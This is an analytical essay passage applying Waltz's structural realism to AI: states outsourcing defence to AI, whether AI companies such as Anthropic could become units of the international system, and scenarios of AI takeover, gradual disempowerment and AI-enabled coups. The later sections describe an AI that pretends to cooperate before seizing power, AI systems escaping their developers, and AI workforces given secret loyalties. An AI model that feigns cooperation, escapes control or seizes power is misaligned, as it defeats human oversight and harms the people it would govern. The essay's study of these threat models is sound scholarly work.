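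Suppose forty states placed their defence under American AI and thirty placed theirs under Chinese AI, with no right to withdraw. If the United States and China also protected these states and could command them, Waltz would have to recognise a hierarchy inside each group. But no government would rule the United States and China, so the system as a whole would still be anarchic and bipolar. In his theory, different functions would become part of the international structure only if hierarchy also replaced anarchy among the great powers.

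Under Buzan, Jones and Little's approach, the structure could change much earlier. It would matter that seventy states had stopped performing a task that the United States and China still performed, even if neither leader had gained a formal right to command them. Their approach describes such a world better, because most governments would have given up what Waltz considers the most important task in a self-help system, and it would be odd to call the structure unchanged.

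The earlier threshold is harder to apply because nearly every army buys something from abroad. A reasonable minimum is that the state has handed over the whole task and could not take it back in time to fight a war. A state that keeps a copy of the model, chips to run it and soldiers who can manage without it has bought a service, while a state with none of these has given up a function, even if no treaty obliges it to obey its supplier.

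## Could companies or AI systems become the units of the system?

Private companies own most of the AI that governments might rent for their tax offices or air defences, and some writers expect those companies to become powers themselves. Others expect AI systems to take power. Either development would change what the units are, but Waltz's three parts describe how the units are arranged, and he applies the same definition to city-states, empires and nations.

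The units can therefore change while the ordering principle stays the same. In the fifteenth century the main powers of Italy included Venice, Milan and Florence, which hired armies and formed alliances against one another. Within a hundred years France and Spain were fighting over the peninsula, and Spain ruled Milan. Much larger states had replaced the cities as the main powers, but no government stood above those states either. If companies or AI systems replaced states, the system might still be anarchic.

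### Why Waltz counts only states

On pages 93 to 95 of *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz grants that states have never been the only actors in international politics. He defines structure by the major actors, much as an economist might describe the market for phone operating systems by counting Apple and Google and ignoring a few small rivals.

Waltz considers states the major actors because they set the terms for everyone else. Governments may leave companies alone for years, but "when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate". In 1970 Western companies controlled most of the oil production in the Persian Gulf. By 1980 Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had nationalised those companies' local operations or bought them out. Chinese regulators also overruled a technology company in November 2020, when they halted Ant Group's share sale, worth more than $34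 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in public.

Waltz also points out that firms die much more often than states. He asks which of six states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Uganda, and five companies, including Ford, IBM and Shell, will still exist in a hundred years. "I would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda," he writes. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, while Ford, IBM and Shell are still in business. One bad example does not refute a claim about death rates, but a long life is weak evidence of importance. The Catholic Church has outlived almost every state and is not now considered a great power.

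Waltz's argument about rules is the better one. It leads him to conclude that we would need a theory that denies states their central role only if nonstate actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few minor states. In 1979 he saw no sign of this.

### How big are the AI companies?

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $81 billion. That is close to what Britain spends on its armed forces in a year. Anthropic had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. This is roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, although Anthropic expects to incur only about half of the committed amount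 by the end of 2030.

These comparisons make the company look more like a state than it is. The American government collects over sixty times as much revenue, and it can compel people to pay, whereas Anthropic has to persuade its customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $16.96 billion. OpenAI's size is less certain, but neither of two reported revenue figures would bring it close to a great power. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue near $50 billion, whereas Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September.

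Much of Anthropic's spending also makes it dependent on other companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Both companies develop their own AI models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic also relies on Microsoft, Google and Broadcom, and that it could suffer if cloud providers favoured their own products.

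Governments control or can interrupt most of what these companies need. Anthropic warns that it may remain dependent on Taiwan's chip factories for the foreseeable future. A Chinese blockade of the island could therefore damage an American AI company. Data centres need electricity, water and planning permission, all of which depend on public authorities.

The US government has already acted against Anthropic. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, drawing on reporting by Politico, reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its tools to be used in certain offensive operations. The Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models and lifted the restrictions in late June 2026. Anthropic now warns investors that officials might investigate it, enforce rules selectively, pass it over for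 contracts or refuse visas to its staff.

Lawyers use a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, so these warnings are not forecasts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors in the same document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the Pentagon's label and the export restrictions had already happened. The company also treats the government's attitude towards it as a danger to its business, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). Great powers, by contrast, do not normally need an export licence from another great power to sell their own products.

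### Bremmer's "technopolar" world

Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks technology companies are nonetheless becoming geopolitical powers. In his 2021 essay "The Technopolar Moment", excerpted by The Living Library, he writes that a handful of them rival states for geopolitical influence. He cites Facebook and Twitter's suspension of a sitting president's accounts after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a 2025 follow-up, also excerpted there, he says these companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space and increasingly over the physical world.

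Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, is probably the best evidence that a company could become a unit of the system. Ukraine's army relied on it after Russia invaded in 2022, and Musk has said that he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, a decision by a private citizen that mattered in a war between states.

Other writers see a less dramatic shift. Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, observes that states still legislate but often govern through companies, whose internal rules affect online speech and data storage as much as national law does. Majidi and Baizidi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Paradigm Shift*, expect AI to give large companies some of the power that states once monopolised, and think this could bring about a new paradigm in international relations theory. But their article also describes AI strategies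 by the Chinese and American governments, which suggests that states still lead much of the competition.

Most of this evidence shows influence, which falls short of Waltz's condition. Facebook and Twitter silenced Donald Trump for a time, but he returned to the presidency in 2025 with power over both companies that neither had over him. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink services in Ukraine in 2023. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, a reply to Bremmer, notes that people often call corporations colossal relative to smaller countries. That comparison would not satisfy Waltz's condition, which concerns the great powers. The Week's *Is big tech its own country?* quotes Bremmer himself accepting that the companies "face constraints on their power to act".

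He has not predicted a clear victory for the companies either. In 2021 he sketched three futures, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, and in one of them states reasserted control over a fragmented cyberspace. The subtitle of his 2025 essay refers to a "fusion" of technological and state power. If Washington can direct what American AI companies do, their abilities add to the capabilities of the United States, which could affect polarity but would not make the companies units.

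### What would make a company a unit?

The English East India Company came closer to being a unit of the international system than any technology company has. It governed Bengal from the 1760s, collected taxes, made treaties and fought wars, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, mostly Indian soldiers. It was stronger than many states. But its charter came from Britain, the Royal Navy protected its sea routes, and Parliament had regulated it since 1773. After a rebellion broke out in India in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

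Having an army was not enough to make the Company a unit of the system, because it could not refuse an order from Parliament. Legal immunity is not enough either. The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic lay order that runs hospitals and relief work, issues passports and has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states, but it has this status because states choose to recognise it.

An AI company would meet Waltz's condition if it could defy every great power and survive their attempts to stop it. It would need its own armed forces, and supplies of chips and electricity that no government could cut off. Anthropic's refusal to permit some military uses of its models was not defiance of this kind, because the law of its own country allows the company to turn down a customer.

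AI might make private armies easier to build, since machines could replace the soldiers a company would otherwise have to recruit. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses "self-built hard power", in which a private group builds AI-controlled armed forces. The group would have to build factories and test weapons on some state's territory, and that state's government would have strong reason to intervene. The group might succeed only if it moved very fast, deceived the authorities or had their help at first.

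Suppose a company could hold its own against the United States and China. The system would have three great powers, one of them a company. Anarchy would continue, and the company would have to do much of what governments had done for it, such as guarding its buildings and deterring attacks. It would probably come to look more like a state, as Waltz's argument about like units implies.

### One AI system that dominates everyone

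An AI system might also escape its developers' control and become more powerful than any government. Amadori and colleagues describe ways people could lose control, from a sudden takeover by one system that had pretended to cooperate to a gradual handover of economic and political functions.

If one AI system came to dominate the world, the result could be hierarchy, but power alone would not be enough. Like a dominant state, the AI would have to command the other units and take over responsibility for protecting them. An AI that allocated territory, settled disputes between countries and stopped them from fighting would be a world government, even if no human had agreed to it. Under it, the United States and China might survive as something like provinces.

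An AI might have no interest in governing people. In 2009, chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park took over land from a neighbouring group after years of killing its members. Humans could easily have overpowered both groups, but they did not police them. An AI could similarly take the land and energy it wanted and leave human states to fight over the rest. Those states would still have to protect themselves from one another, so they would remain in anarchy alongside a far stronger unit.

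If the AI killed everyone, the classification would lapse. A single AI with nobody left to interact with would not form a system.

### Several AI systems without a superior

Several AI systems might become independent of their makers at about the same time. If five of them each controlled data centres, power stations, factories and weapons, and none could command the others, the system would still be anarchic, but it would have AI systems as units. If two were far stronger than the rest, it would also be bipolar, and any surviving human states might rank as minor powers.

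Waltz assumes that units seek to survive. This could be true of AI systems even if they had no human fears or ambitions, because a system that made no effort to avoid destruction would tend to lose its resources to systems that did.

The units could be hard to count because one AI can run as thousands of copies in many places. The best test is probably whether the copies answer to a common authority. A thousand copies that follow the same instructions are one unit, just as a state with a thousand officials is. If the copies in Texas and Norway began to pursue conflicting aims and nothing could settle their disputes, they would be two units.

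Waltz's definition would still fit a world whose units were AI systems, but his predictions might fit it less well. His evidence about balancing comes from states run by people, who cannot read each other's minds. AI systems might be able to inspect one another's code, which would let them make promises that rivals could check. They might also merge more readily than France and Germany would. Either ability could help them end anarchy by agreement, but the system would remain anarchic until they set up a common authority.

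### States that keep their form while AI governs

The third possibility could occur without any AI system seizing power or wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens reasonably well partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry about a coup or an uprising.

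AI could remove a government's need for its people one function at a time. If taxes on AI companies paid for the government, it would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, which can depend less on their citizens because their revenue comes from abroad. If machines also did the policing, there would be no officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws meant. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

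This is a unit-level change by Waltz's test. The United States and China would still be separate states with nobody above them, and the number of great powers could stay the same. The change would be in who, or what, makes the decisions inside each state. Waltz leaves that out of structure, just as he leaves out whether a king or a parliament rules.

That classification doesn't measure how serious the change would be. Waltz also classed nuclear weapons as a unit-level change, and the change from AI could be greater. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

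The existing structure could also help bring about the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to be one of the main pressures, because a country that kept people in charge of its defence and economy might fall behind one that handed more power to AI. In Waltz's terms this is competition, and they cite research by MacInnes and others, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI to protect citizens' influence would need international coordination. Although the structure does not change, Waltz's theory explains why governments might accept an outcome that few of their citizens wanted.

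How far the process would go is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption seems open to doubt, because building better AI takes stable power grids, chip factories and public order. A government that had stopped looking after its people might find these harder to maintain, at least until machines could do all the work.

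The important exception to calling this a unit-level change is the case where a single AI system, or copies of it with a common aim, makes the decisions in both Washington and Beijing. The two governments might then be legally separate but not independent in practice. England and Scotland were in a similar position after 1603, when King James VI of Scotland also became king of England. They kept separate parliaments and laws for another century, but one man directed the foreign policy of both. Whether anarchy had survived between the United States and China would depend on whether the AI systems running them could still come into conflict with nobody to overrule them.

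### Seizing a state with AI's help

AI could also help a small group take over a government. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

Coups usually need the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI workforce might not refuse. Forethought is concerned that developers could make it loyal only to an institution's leaders, or give it secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people might also get exclusive access to systems that are far better than any human expert at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

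A successful coup would be a change inside a unit. If the head of an AI company overthrew the American government, that person would rule the United States, and the company would not become a separate great power. China would still face one American state, and neither country would answer to the other.

Like the Soviet reforms, a coup can still have structural effects later. The failed 1991 coup fatally weakened the central government that the plotters wanted to save. Amadori and colleagues similarly doubt whether a state that won an AI race could stay internally stable. If a struggle for control of its AI broke up that state, the number of great powers could fall. If plotters took over a state with a decisive strategic advantage, they would gain the means to dominate the others, and might have fewer scruples about doing so than the government they had removed.
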